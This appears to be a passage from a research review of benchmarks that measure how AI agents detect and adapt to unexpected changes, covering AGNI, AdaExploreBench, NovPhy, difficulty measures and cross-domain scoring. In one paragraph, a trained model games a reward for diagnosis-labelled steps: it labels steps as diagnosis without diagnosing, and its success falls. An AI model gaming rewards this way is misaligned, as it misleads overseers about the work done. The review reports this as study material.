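GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed changes about equally often, but GPT-5.5 almost always went on to diagnose them. GPT-5.5 never recognised the change in about 19% of runs and failed in about 26% overall, so most of its failures look like failures to notice. Grok-4.20 missed the change in only 20% of runs but failed in about 65%, so it mostly failed to cope. A developer would want GPT-5.5 to check its results more often and Grok-4.20 to respond better after something looks wrong.

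Grok retried a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok's next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok in a non-reasoning mode. The judge also relied on visible reasoning and commands, so a model that writes down less of its thinking may receive fewer diagnosis labels. More reasoning did help some models, raising GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, although Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adapted well with reasoning switched off, so reasoning mode can't fully explain the differences between models.

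All seven models succeeded more often after revising their strategy if they had first diagnosed the change. After a revision, GPT-5.5 succeeded 96% of the time with a diagnosis and 68% without one, while Grok succeeded 64% and 20% of the time. This may be partly because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

SAIL-ON, by contrast, found that characterising a novelty did not significantly improve adaptation. Two differences could account for this. First, AGNI discards changes that GPT-5.5 could get past without adapting, so the kind of robust agent that did well in SAIL-ON has little opportunity in its tasks. Second, SAIL-ON asked agents to characterise novelties using its shared hierarchy, as Holder and colleagues explain. Knowing that a novelty is a new "interaction" is much less useful than knowing which setting to switch off.

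### Training on broken assumptions

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks from Endless Terminals. For some versions of the model, they replaced half of these tasks with changed ones from AGNI. They tested each version on the 140 pairs described above, none of which appeared in training.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Original | Changed | Gap in points |
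|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Trained on ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Trained on ordinary tasks only, with a method called ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| Half changed tasks, from different originals | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Half changed tasks, paired with their originals | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| Paired tasks, and the agent labels the purpose of each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

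Ordinary training widened the gap because it helped much more with the original tasks. The gap is a poor measure of ECHO, though, because it grew from 29.2 to 42.4 points even as the model's success on changed tasks rose from a fifth of its success on original ones to nearly two fifths. A developer would surely still prefer the ECHO version.

Training on changed tasks more than doubled the success rate on new ones, compared with training on ordinary tasks by the same method. The benefit was much smaller on TB-Lite, a different set of tasks changed by the same generator, where the success rate rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

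In the last row, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This helped, but rewarding the model for apparently good behaviour was less successful. One reward scheme gave it credit for trying new fixes after a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. The share of failures followed promptly by such a step rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The model had learned to label steps as diagnosis much more reliably than it had learned to diagnose failures.

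### Rules that change during the run

AGNI's environments are already different when the agent arrives. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a hidden rule while the agent is working. It also cites CostBench, which tests how tool-using agents adapt when the costs of their tools change.

In AdaExploreBench, the agent makes decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. For each case it sees eight numbers and chooses one of four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest. Only three of the numbers matter, and a hidden rule combines them into a score that determines the reward for each action. The rule may add the numbers up, require several conditions to hold together, require only one of them, or check them in order of priority.

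Each of the 256 episodes has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases, called *probes*, and see what every action would earn on them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes: a different number replaces one of the three relevant ones and, at the same time, the effect of one of the other two reverses.

By default, the agent keeps its probe results, but the software removes completed cases and the agent's choices from its record, leaving only the earnings. The agent therefore has to collect its own evidence about the rule, although a sudden fall in earnings can alert it to a change. The agent's instructions also include a warning that the rule "may or may not change during the episode" and that a much worse batch could be a sign of a change.

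The main measure, *calibrated accuracy*, gives partial credit for good but imperfect choices. It awards 0 for random choice on average and 100% for perfect choice. If *p* is the agent's average credit and *b* is the credit that random choice would earn, then:

calibrated accuracy = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Wang and colleagues ran two controls that bear on why agents fail. In the *stationary* control, the rule never changes. In the *evidence-given* control, it changes, but completed cases and choices stay in the agent's record. The "changes identified" score measures whether the agent can name exactly which numbers changed role and how, based on questions asked of the agent before the change and at the end.

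| Model | Default | Stationary | Evidence given | Changes identified (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | Not run | Not run | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
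| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 6.3% |

Keeping the rule fixed (the stationary control) raised the score by an average of 5.3 points across the seven models tested, and keeping the evidence raised it by 10.3. (The headline figures of 6.2 and 9.4 exclude Qwen3.5-9B.) The 5.3-point average understates the harm from the rule change, because about half of each episode comes before it. If models scored equally well in both versions before the change, a 5.3-point difference over the whole episode means a difference of more than 10 points after it.

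GPT-6 Sol's results are a reason to check that assumption. Its scores with and without a rule change are nearly equal, yet Wang and colleagues report that all six models performing clearly above chance ended 7 to 19 points below their own level before the change. GPT-6 Sol made only 57 different probes per episode when the rule stayed fixed, compared with 99 when it changed. It may therefore have learned the fixed rule less thoroughly, which would hide how much the change lowered its score.

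Wang and colleagues interpret the evidence-given control as a sign that models reason well from evidence but collect it poorly. That seems right for learning the rules, but the control provides little evidence about adaptation. None of the seven models improved by more than two points at identifying changes when it kept the evidence, and Qwen3.8-27B fell from 25.9% to 13.9%. Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped repeating old probes, although repeating them is the most direct way to discover that an old result no longer holds.

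Neither control tells the agent that the rule has changed, so AdaExploreBench cannot separate noticing from coping the way disclosure does. The closest evidence comes from the questions, where the agent gave identical descriptions of the rule before and after the change in 36.3% of episodes (12.1% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna). Some of these agents may have noticed their earnings falling but failed to find a better description.

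In one episode, GPT-6 Sol only partly diagnosed a change while scheduling work in a factory. A rising production rate had been a reason for milder intervention, but after the change it was a reason for stronger intervention. GPT-6 Sol tried two probes that differed only in the production rate. When the rate was rising instead of falling, authorising overtime earned 0.12 instead of −0.08 and a milder action earned less, so the agent's own results showed the reversal. It correctly identified which number had become part of the rule, but at the end it still described a rising production rate as a reason for milder intervention.

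Sending GPT-6 Luna a single message after the change, such as "the rule has just changed", would make this a given-detection test. If its score rose sharply with the message, it had been failing to notice the change. If its score stayed the same, the difficulty would be in finding the new rule.

### What "before" means for a pretrained model

Under Pinto and colleagues' protocol, agents train only on ordinary instances, so evaluators know what each agent experienced before the change. Language models have already been trained on enormous amounts of text and code, and outsiders rarely know what that data contained.

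In AGNI, the agent never experiences the original environment during a run on a changed task. The "before" score comes from separate runs, and the assumption that a folder is writable comes from the model's training. AGNI therefore tests a practical skill, coping with a computer that differs from what the agent expects. It doesn't test whether the agent can abandon a method that worked earlier in the run. AdaExploreBench does, because its agents learn the old rule during the same episode.

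Many of AGNI's changes are also familiar faults. A GPT-5.5 judge rated 72% of the 345 changes at least 4 out of 5 for plausibility, a score for recognisable changes to real systems. A model is more likely to have read about a fault if it is common. Under the agent-based definition of Muhammad and colleagues, an encoding problem that a model can name from memory may be unexpected where it appears, but it isn't novel to the model.

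This makes differences between models hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B improved greatly after training on AGNI's changes. A commercial model trained on similar broken environments would probably have a smaller adaptation gap too, and outsiders could easily mistake the effect of that training for a general ability to adapt.

AdaExploreBench generates its rules, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular one in training. But the numbers have everyday meanings, and before the change each relevant number has its ordinary effect. A reversal then makes one of them work against common sense. Across all eight models, agents identified 33.5% of the changes to which numbers mattered but only 10.8% of the reversals. Wang and colleagues point out that a reversal is harder to get right because the agent must know the direction both before and after it. The models' general knowledge may also have made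 reversals harder to identify. Evaluators could test this by replacing the names of the numbers with neutral labels, such as "field A", and checking whether agents identify more reversals.

For command-line agents, evaluators could equalise prior knowledge by inventing a tool that no model has read about. Each agent would receive the manual and complete several tasks before the tool's behaviour changed. Evaluators would tell one group nothing about the change, a second group only that something had changed, and a third group exactly what had changed. Comparing the first two groups would show how much performance agents lose by not noticing the change, and comparing the second and third would show how much they lose by being unable to diagnose it.

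## How hard a novelty is

An agent's score after a novelty is introduced depends on both the agent and the novelty. If one agent copes with a recoloured pig and another fails when gravity reverses, their scores don't show which adapts better. To compare the agents, evaluators need to know how hard each novelty is, which can mean how large the change is, how hard it is to detect, or how hard it is to adapt to.

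In CartPole, a larger change is not necessarily harder to adapt to. Boult and colleagues found that their dissimilarity measure rose as they altered the force of the agent's push, but moderate changes did not lower the performance of an agent that never adapts.

Three changes to Angry Birds in *NovPhy* separate all three quantities:

| Change | How much of the game it alters | Did people notice? | Did players adapt? |
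|---|---|---|---|
| An upward air current gets stronger, in tasks that need one direct hit | One number | Less often than in any other kind of task | People who missed it did about as well as those who noticed |
| The slingshot moves from the left to the right | One position | Always | People passed 97% of their last tasks, agents none |
| Gravity pulls upwards | The movement of every loose object | In 96% of trials, and then at once | People passed 92%, agents 3% at most |

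### Representation edit distance

Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes to predict the difficulty of adapting from the amount of its own knowledge that an agent has to rewrite. An agent's model of the world consists of a representation, such as a network of facts, and a program that reads it to make predictions. The program stays about the same size, so only the representation counts. The calculation has three steps:

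1. Take the smallest representation that does the task well enough after the change, compress it, and measure its length, C_post.
2. Remove everything that the agent had to learn because of the change, and measure the compressed length again, C_pre.
3. Divide the difference by the full length.

RED = (C_post − C_pre) / C_post

If a compressed description of Monopoly takes 1,000 bits and a new type of building adds 50, the representation edit distance (RED) is 50/1,050, or about 0.05. No program can compute the shortest possible description of something, so Alspector suggests using ordinary compression software instead. The same method applies to a curve fitted to data or to the connection strengths in a neural network.

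A novelty's edit distance depends on the task. Alspector's example is the coronavirus. At first, knowing that it was an infectious disease was enough to justify quarantine and hand-washing. Recommending masks required also knowing that it spreads through the air, and making vaccines required knowing its genome and the structure of its proteins. The edit distance is therefore small for a public health officer and large for a vaccine developer.

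Alspector's final difficulty score is RED divided by the sum of the agent's prior knowledge and its relevant experience. The score's meaning is unclear because Alspector describes it in one place as the difficulty of adapting and in another as the agent's ability to adapt. Alspector reports no experiments and leaves testing to later work.

A more basic problem is that RED measures how long a repair is, not how hard it is to find. Changing one digit of a password is a tiny edit, but someone who doesn't know the new digit may need many attempts. Results on the hidden rules in AdaExploreBench suggest that this difference matters. Reversing the effect of a number is a smaller edit than replacing one relevant number with another, yet models identified reversals much less often, although the scoring also made reversals harder to get right.

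### How hard a change is to detect

Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, measure detection difficulty without running any agent. They consider objects that look normal but behave differently, such as an unusually bouncy block. A player can discover the change only by making the object move, so the difficulty depends on the layout of the level. Their method works through each level as follows:

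1. Find the objects that a bird can hit directly.
2. For each of these targets, predict which other objects would fall, slide or tip over.
3. Check whether an altered object would move in a revealing way. A block with unusual friction reveals it by sliding but not by dropping from above.
4. Calculate two scores between 0 and 1.

*Probabilistic interaction difficulty* adds up, one bird at a time, the share of targets that would reveal nothing. If no target would reveal the change, the method simulates a shot at the most informative one and moves on to the next bird. Once at least one target would reveal the change, it adds that bird's share, stops, and divides the total by the number of birds. *Best-shot interaction difficulty* assumes the player always fires at the most informative target, and gives the share of birds used up before the revealing shot.

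Suppose a level has four birds and five targets. At first no target would reveal the change, but after one shot two of the five would, including the most informative one. The probabilistic score is (1 + 3/5)/4 = 0.40, and the best-shot score is 1/4 = 0.25. Pinto and colleagues average the two, which gives about 0.33.

Pinto and colleagues tested the measure on 20 human players. After practising on ten ordinary levels, each player attempted 15 changed levels once. In the changed levels, pigs fell more slowly, wooden blocks were four times as bouncy, or stone blocks were five times as durable. For each change, the researchers generated 100 levels, split them into easy, medium and hard thirds by calculated difficulty, and picked test levels at random from each third.

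For all three changes, the share of players who noticed was highest in the easy levels and lowest in the hard ones. Everyone noticed the slow-falling pigs in the easy levels, and nobody did in the hard ones. The number of shots players needed to report a change matched the difficulty levels less closely. They needed more shots to report durable stone in easy levels than in medium ones, apparently because some fired extra shots to make sure.

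The result for the pigs is striking because the change was identical in every level. A single detection rate for "slow-falling pigs" therefore depends largely on which levels a benchmark uses. The evidence is thin, however, because the 15 levels cover nine combinations of change and difficulty, an average of fewer than two levels each. The measure also ignores the size of a change, so a block twice as heavy as normal gets the same score as one three times as heavy. It assumes a player who never overlooks an odd movement, so it gives a lower bound on the difficulty for real players.

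### How hard a change is to adapt to

In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) compare the solutions to Angry Birds levels before and after a change. A solution is a series of shots that destroys every pig. Listing every solution to a level is impossible, so the researchers sample them. For each novelty, they take 100 levels and let 50 agents that shoot at random explore the versions with and without the change for 100 episodes.

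They then compare solutions with the same number of shots. If A is the set of solutions found before the change and B the set found after it, the score for that number of shots is:

(|A| − |B| + total distance from old solutions to their nearest new ones) / larger of |A| and |B|

The distance between two solutions ranges from 0 for identical shots to 1 for shots as different as possible, and the total includes only as many old solutions as the smaller set contains. Suppose the random agents find ten one-shot solutions before a change and four after it, and each of four old solutions is 0.2 away from its nearest replacement. The score is (6 + 0.8)/10 = 0.68. If they instead find four before and ten after, with the same distances, the score is (−6 + 0.8)/10 = −0.52. A negative score means the change made solutions easier to find.

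Nikonova and colleagues combine the scores for different numbers of shots and call a novelty easy if the result is zero or less, medium if it is up to 0.3, and hard if it is higher. To check these predictions, they ran agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels for each of 12 novelties. The table groups their results by predicted difficulty and shows average changes calculated from the published figures.

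| Predicted difficulty | Change in pass rate for each novelty (%) | Average change (%) | Average pass rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +20, −5, −7, −13 | −1 | 39.5% |
| Medium | −2, −7, −9, −17, −19 | −11 | 38.7% |
| Hard | −10, −13, −35 | −19 | 22.1% |

The average pass rate falls as predicted difficulty rises, although the averages for easy and medium novelties differ by less than a percentage point. One "easy" novelty lowered the pass rate by 13%, while one "medium" novelty lowered it by only 2%. Nikonova and colleagues consider both misclassified and attribute this to the randomness of the sampling agents or the small number of sampled levels.

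Two of the medium novelties did more damage than two of the hard ones. Ranking the 12 novelties by their actual effect and dividing them into groups of the same sizes puts at least six in a different group from the predicted one. The averages also depend heavily on the two extreme results, +20 and −35. Without them, the average changes are about −8%, −11% and −12%. The method seems able to identify very harmful or very helpful changes, but not to rank the ones in between.

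### NovPhy's 40 combinations

*NovPhy* crosses one novelty from each of SAIL-ON's eight levels with five physical scenarios, giving 40 combinations. In the *single force* scenario, the player must destroy the target with one direct force, while the *multiple forces* scenario requires several. In the other three, the player must make something roll, fall or slide into the target, respectively. Each combination has one template for tasks with the novelty and a matching one for tasks without it. A generator varied the positions of objects in these templates and added distracting objects.

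Each of 11 agents played 40 trials per combination, or 1,600 in all. Six were versions of two reinforcement-learning agents: DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each shot, and Relational, which also represents relations between objects. The Offline versions stopped learning before the trial, the Online versions continued their normal training, and the Adapt versions had an extra component for adapting quickly. A seventh agent, Naive Adapt, searched for a shot that worked and repeated it. The evaluators told these seven when the novelty appeared. The other four, three rule-based agents and one that shot at random, had to detect it themselves.

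The 47 human players had little or no experience with the game. Each played ten trials with one to four ordinary tasks and four changed ones, so about a dozen people attempted each combination. They detected the novelty correctly in 96% of trials and needed an average of 1.07 changed tasks to do so (the best possible is 1).

People took slightly longer to notice the three novelties that are invisible until something moves: the stronger air current, the magnetic wooden objects and the air current that pushes down instead of up. The average delay was 1.12 to 1.19 tasks for these three and 1.00 to 1.05 for the other five. People also passed only 58% to 65% of tasks with these three, compared with 66% to 94% with the others. This fits a prediction by Boult and colleagues that novelties will be harder when the change in the world doesn't match the change in what the agent observes. But *NovPhy*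 attributes the lower pass rates to the accurate shots these tasks require, and its design can't separate the two explanations.

Noticing a change helped people only when they had to play very differently. People who noticed the downward air current in the rolling tasks, which calls for a considerably different shot, did significantly better than those who didn't. The stronger current in the single-force tasks required only a slight correction of the aim, and there was no significant difference between those who noticed it and those who didn't. In most other combinations of change and task, everyone noticed, so no comparison was possible.

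### Why detection becomes trivial

*NovPhy* pairs every changed task with an ordinary one that needs a different solution, so that an agent must adapt to pass. This also lets an agent detect the novelty just by counting its failures, without noticing a fan or a magnetic block. The paper suggests separate detection trials in which the same solution works before and after the change, but omits them because its main focus is adaptation.

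The four agents that had to detect the novelty used almost exactly this method, each raising an alarm when its recent pass rate moved far enough from its earlier or expected one. The best of them, Datalab, correctly detected fewer than half of the changes. Counting failures works only for an agent that was succeeding before. Pig Shooter tends to get the same result in every task of a trial, so its pass rate is little help in detecting a change. The designers also tried several alarm settings for each agent and published the results for the best one, which makes the detection rates look better than they would have with a setting chosen in advance.

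These rates are therefore a poor measure of how hard each novelty is to detect. When an agent can spot a change only by failing, its detection score depends on how well it did the ordinary task and how much the change hurt its performance.

### Does the type of novelty predict its difficulty?

The adaptation results are more useful, partly because they include frozen copies of the agents (the Offline agents), which SAIL-ON's measures lack. The table gives final pass rates, which cover the last 20 of 40 changed tasks for agents and the last two of four for people.

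| Novelty | People | DQN Offline | DQN Adapt | Relational Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Agents: a fan | 85% | 6% | 73% | 67% |
| Actions: a stronger air current | 78% | 7% | 56% | 63% |
| Interactions: magnetic objects | 69% | 10% | 75% | 72% |
| Relations: the slingshot moves | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules: gravity pulls upwards | 92% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
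| Goals: the air current pushes down | 78% | 7% | 45% | 54% |
| Events: a storm | 76% | 27% | 21% | 20% |

The Adapt agents beat people only on magnetic objects, and they had ten times as many changed tasks to learn from.

Langley turned SAIL-ON's early ranking of novelties into the hypothesis that agents will recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes (structures) than from changes to interactions and capabilities (processes). At first sight, these results support it, since people and both Adapt agents did better with the new colour, a changed attribute, than with the magnetic objects or the stronger air current.

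But the new colour barely tests recovery. DQN Offline, which can't adapt, still passed 65% of those tasks, so there was much less lost performance to recover. Langley had warned that changing the colour of a landscape may have no effect on an agent that collects objects.

The fan makes a fairer comparison. It is a new category of object, and DQN Offline scored 6% with it, close to its 7% and 10% on the two process changes. DQN Adapt reached 73% with the fan, 56% with the stronger current and 75% with the magnetic objects, and Relational Adapt's scores fall in the same order. For these agents, the fan, a structural change, falls between the two process changes, which doesn't support the hypothesis. People, however, did best with the fan. The comparison is still imperfect, because a fan that blows things about also adds a new process.

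The agents failed completely on two novelties, the moved slingshot and the inverted gravity, which belong to neither side of Langley's comparison. All the Adapt agents relied on a supplied *trajectory planner*, which calculates how to aim at a given point and assumes that the slingshot is on the left and that gravity pulls down. People had no such tool to mislead them, and the moved slingshot was the easiest change for them.

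Langley also predicted that global changes would do more damage than local ones, but that agents would recover from them faster because every action provides evidence of the change. Inverted gravity, a global change, did reduce the agents' pass rates to almost nothing, but the agents never recovered because they couldn't revise the part of themselves that was wrong.

Type alone therefore doesn't predict difficulty well in NovPhy. A stronger test would need several novelties of each type, matched by how far they lower a frozen agent's score. It would also need more than one game, since Doctor and colleagues expect a domain's complexity to affect difficulty too.

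### Difficulty inferred from failure

Many evaluators would find it simplest to call a novelty hard if most agents fail on it, but difficulty defined this way can't explain the failures. If every agent fails under inverted gravity, saying that they failed because it was hard is circular, since "hard" means only that agents fail.

*AI Evaluation* (2014) describes two ways to estimate difficulty. Researchers can derive it from the complexity of the problem, or infer it from the results of a population of solvers, as psychologists do with human test-takers. Pinto and colleagues' detection measure uses the first method. If an altered block looks normal and no bird can reach it, a player will miss the change, and researchers can establish this before anyone plays the level.

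The usual reply to the circularity objection is to estimate difficulty using solvers that are separate from the agents under test. Nikonova and colleagues estimated it with random agents and checked the estimate with other agents. The estimate could have been wrong, and partly was, so it gave information about the other agents beyond their own scores.

A separate panel removes the circularity, but its estimate may not carry over to other agents. A panel of people would rate the moved slingshot as the easiest of NovPhy's eight novelties and the magnetic objects as the hardest. DQN Adapt failed every task with the moved slingshot and did better with the magnetic objects than with any other novelty except the new colour. A panel of learning agents would overestimate the difficulty of the moved slingshot and rate it as practically impossible, because its agents share a planner that can't handle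 it. Singh and colleagues point out that their adaptation gap also depends partly on how good a model was at the original task, so averaging the gap over several models would not isolate the difficulty of the change.

Panels are also expensive to run. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses 32 runs per question for some short mathematics tests but only one per task for agentic benchmarks. A single run can't show whether a model passes a task nearly always or only half the time. Repeated runs are a further problem for human panels, because evaluators can reset an agent between runs, but a person can meet a given novelty for the first time only once.

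Evaluators can use a good panel to predict that a new agent will probably fail, but not to explain why. For the moved slingshot, one specific explanation is that the planner can't aim from the right. Evaluators could test this by giving the same agents a planner that can. The results would show whether the planner or something else about the change made the agents fail.

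## Comparing adaptation across games and simulators

To show that an agent adapts well in general, as DARPA wanted, researchers have to put results from different games side by side. Suppose one agent has a novelty reaction performance (NRP) of 0.9 in Monopoly and another has 0.9 in Angry Birds, where NRP is the agent's score after the change divided by a baseline agent's score before it. The conclusion that they adapt equally well needs four premises:

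1. The novelties correspond, so that a change at one level asks as much of an agent in Monopoly as in Angry Birds.
2. The score scales correspond, so that losing a tenth of the score is an equally serious loss in both games.
3. The baseline agents are equally strong for their games.
4. The games are similarly complex, so that recovery is about equally hard in both.

If one premise is false, the two agents could differ greatly in ability and still get the same number.

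### Changes with the same label

Some of the best evidence on the first premise comes from Hydra, a single agent design used in three domains. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. They built Hydra for Science Birds, the Polycraft pogo-stick task (PogoStick) and CartPole++, a version of CartPole in which the agent can push the cart in four directions. They sort novelties into eight types that resemble SAIL-ON's levels, and the table gives their examples for five.

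| Type | CartPole++ | Science Birds | PogoStick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | The cart is heavier | Birds leave the slingshot faster | Trees yield more logs |
| Interaction | Objects bounce with a different energy | Red birds pass through platforms | Trees grown from saplings leave a new sapling when cut |
| Activity | Blocks attract the pole | Platforms move up and down | Traders supply the pogo stick |
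| Constraints | Gravity changes | Gravity changes | The map shifts from its original position |
| Processes | No example | A storm affects the birds' flight | Wind moves the player's character |

The "activity" row is the clearest mismatch. A pole that swings towards nearby blocks makes balancing harder, while a trader who supplies the pogo stick could save the agent most of its work. The labels also vary within one domain. Mohan and colleagues list extra logs as an attribute novelty in their table of types, but call the same kind of change an interaction novelty when they test it.

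The same change can affect an agent differently in different domains. Raising gravity from 9.81 to 20 in CartPole++ had little effect on Hydra, which did not try to revise its model. In Science Birds, stronger gravity made Hydra's birds fall short, and its performance dropped sharply.

The agent's design also matters. Boult and colleagues found that moderate changes in push force made no difference to their agent in ordinary CartPole. In CartPole++, doubling the push force cut a non-adaptive Hydra agent's score by 80 to 90%. The results probably differ because Boult's agent chooses each push afresh, whereas Hydra plans up to 200 steps ahead and small errors in its predictions add up. The first premise therefore fails even between two versions of CartPole.

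### Scales with different ceilings

In Monopoly, the score is the agent's win rate, which would be 25% for each of four equal players. In CartPole++, the score is how long the pole stays up, and a competent agent reaches the maximum of 200 steps. Angry Birds awards points for destruction, so the maximum score is higher on levels with more to destroy.

These differences limit the NRP that an agent can reach. If the Monopoly baseline is one of four equal players, an agent that wins every game has an NRP of 100/25, or 4. If the CartPole++ baseline already lasts the full 200 steps, no agent can score above 200/200, or 1. An NRP of 1 is then a perfect result in CartPole++ but an average one in Monopoly. Expressing NRP as the agent's share of the combined agent and baseline scores doesn't make the two domains comparable, because the maximum is still 0.8 in Monopoly and 0.5 in CartPole++.

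Ratios also depend on where a scale starts. Suppose a baseline agent scores 100 before a change and the tested agent scores 60 after it, so NRP is 0.6. If the game gave every player 900 extra points, the scores would be 1,000 and 960, and NRP would be 0.96, even though neither agent played differently. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ratio at 0.6.

In PogoStick, the percentage change in an agent's score depends heavily on the fixed reward for finishing. According to Mohan and colleagues, an agent gets 128,000 points for finishing and loses points for each action. When trees yielded more logs, Hydra needed fewer actions and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000, an increase of 50%. If it finished every game, the points it lost to actions fell only from about 118,000 to 113,000, or about 4%. With a reward of 228,000 for finishing, the same improvement would have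 raised its score from about 110,000 to 115,000, or about 5%. An agent that doesn't finish gets 64,000 points minus the same deductions for its actions, so on a literal reading, Hydra would have scored far more by giving up at once.

### Rescaling and ranking

One remedy is to place each score between those of a random agent and the best known agent:

scaled score = (agent − random) / (best − random)

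If the random agent scores 20 and the best agent scores 100, an agent with 60 gets (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.5. If every agent gets 900 free points, the calculation becomes (960 − 920)/(1,000 − 920), which is still 0.5. Adding a constant to every score or changing the units does not affect the result.

Scaling scores between those of a random agent and the best agent can't make intermediate scores mean the same thing in different domains. Suppose random agents score almost nothing in both Monopoly and CartPole++, while the best agents win 76% of their Monopoly games and last 200 steps in CartPole++. A scaled score of 0.33 then describes a Monopoly player that wins a quarter of its games, the share it would win against equally skilled opponents, and a CartPole++ agent that drops the pole after 66 steps.

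Evaluators also choose what to count. An agent that always drops the pole after 190 of 200 steps scores 95% by survival time but 0% by games completed, and rescaling cannot convert one score into the other. The command-line tests by Singh and colleagues count only completed tasks, so a near miss earns no credit.

The best known agent, used as a reference, can also change. If a new agent scores 180, the scaled score of the agent with 60 falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Evaluators would need to recalculate old results or keep the original reference agents. They also have to measure both reference agents in the changed world, since a novelty can raise or lower the scores that agents can reach. If no agent can do better than chance after the change, the denominator is zero and the scaled score is undefined.

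Ranking agents avoids the need to convert scores from different domains to a common scale. Evaluators run the same agents in every domain and rank them in each one. Coming first in Monopoly, Angry Birds and CartPole++ is good evidence of an agent's general ability.

However, a rank hides the margin between agents. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) illustrates this, although it tests a method for agents to improve their own skills and involves no novelty. In Minecraft, GPT-5.6-Sol led Kimi-K3 by 75.57% to 75.29% after one round of improvement, but Kimi-K3 led by 79.37% to 78.83% after up to three rounds. In another simulator, DiscoveryWorld, Kimi-K3 led by 5.6 points after up to three rounds. A ranking treats that lead the same as GPT-5.6-Sol's 0.3-point lead in Minecraft.

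Ranks also don't show whether an agent adapts better in one domain than in another. An agent could come first in Angry Birds because every other agent's score collapsed, and second in Monopoly even though it recovered fully. Ranks based on scores after a change reflect ordinary skill as well as adaptation.

### The Monopoly solver

The Monopoly agent in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* allows a closer look at that mixture. For each possible move, it looks one step ahead and estimates the value of the resulting position by adding four amounts:

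- the value of the properties it owns that aren't mortgaged
- the rent it expects to collect, minus the rent it expects to pay, over the next few turns
- the same difference over five trips round the board
- the potential rent from the most promising colour group that it could complete.

The agent rules out moves that would leave it too little cash to survive bad luck, then picks the best remaining move. Rents, dice probabilities and the sizes of colour groups are inputs to the calculation, so when one changes, the agent can use the new value without retraining.

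The table compares the solver's results in SAIL-ON's evaluation with those of the best competing team. Leads were calculated before rounding. "Detected" is the share of trials in which the solver correctly reported the novelty.

| Novelty | Detected | Solver's win rate | Best competitor's win rate | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% | 12.9 |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% | 12.7 |
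| Class, medium | 47% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 3.0 |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% | −14.3 |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70.5% | 62.3% | 8.1 |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% | 25.9 |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% | 15.3 |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.5 |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 78.1% | 50.9% | 27.2 |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% | 13.9 |

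Across the nine kinds of novelty, the solver won an average of 69.6% of games and the best competitor won 57.5%. This 12.1-point lead was slightly smaller than the 12.9-point lead before any novelty, and both kept about nine tenths of their pre-novelty win rates. On average, the solver's stronger pre-novelty play is therefore enough to explain its whole lead.

This comparison slightly disadvantages the solver, because the best competitor may be a different team in each row. No single competitor can have averaged more than 57.5%, so the solver may have adapted better than each of them. The best-competitor figures for easy class novelties and easy representation novelties are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

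The solver's lead varied by type of novelty in a way that looks like adaptation. It averaged 0.5 points for class novelties, 16.4 for attribute novelties and 19.2 for representation novelties. This fits the solver's design, since its calculation can take in a new rent or a rearranged board but may leave out some effects of a new class of property. The solver also reads some of the board's current values directly, so it could use them even in the many trials where it never reported a change. Testing a copy with fixed rents and dice probabilities would show how much these updates contributed.

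The choice of baseline could easily outweigh such differences. The solver's 28.9% on hard class novelties gives an NRP of 1.16 if the baseline is an equal player's 25%, which looks like a full recovery. It gives 0.45 if the baseline is the next best team's 63.6%. Opponents matter just as much. When the evaluators put two copies of the solver at a table with a baseline agent, the copies won 40.75% and 39.43% of the games. An evaluator who compares Monopoly with another domain has no obvious way to decide which of these conditions matches the baseline there.

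### What makes a domain complex

The fourth premise requires a measure of complexity that applies to any domain, and Doctor and colleagues set out a framework for one. They use "complexity" for the space of possibilities in a domain and "difficulty" for the challenge a specific novelty poses within it. They divide complexity into intrinsic complexity, which exists whether or not an agent is present, and extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent.

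| Kind | Component | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Environment space | The number and variety of objects, other agents, relations, interactions and rules |
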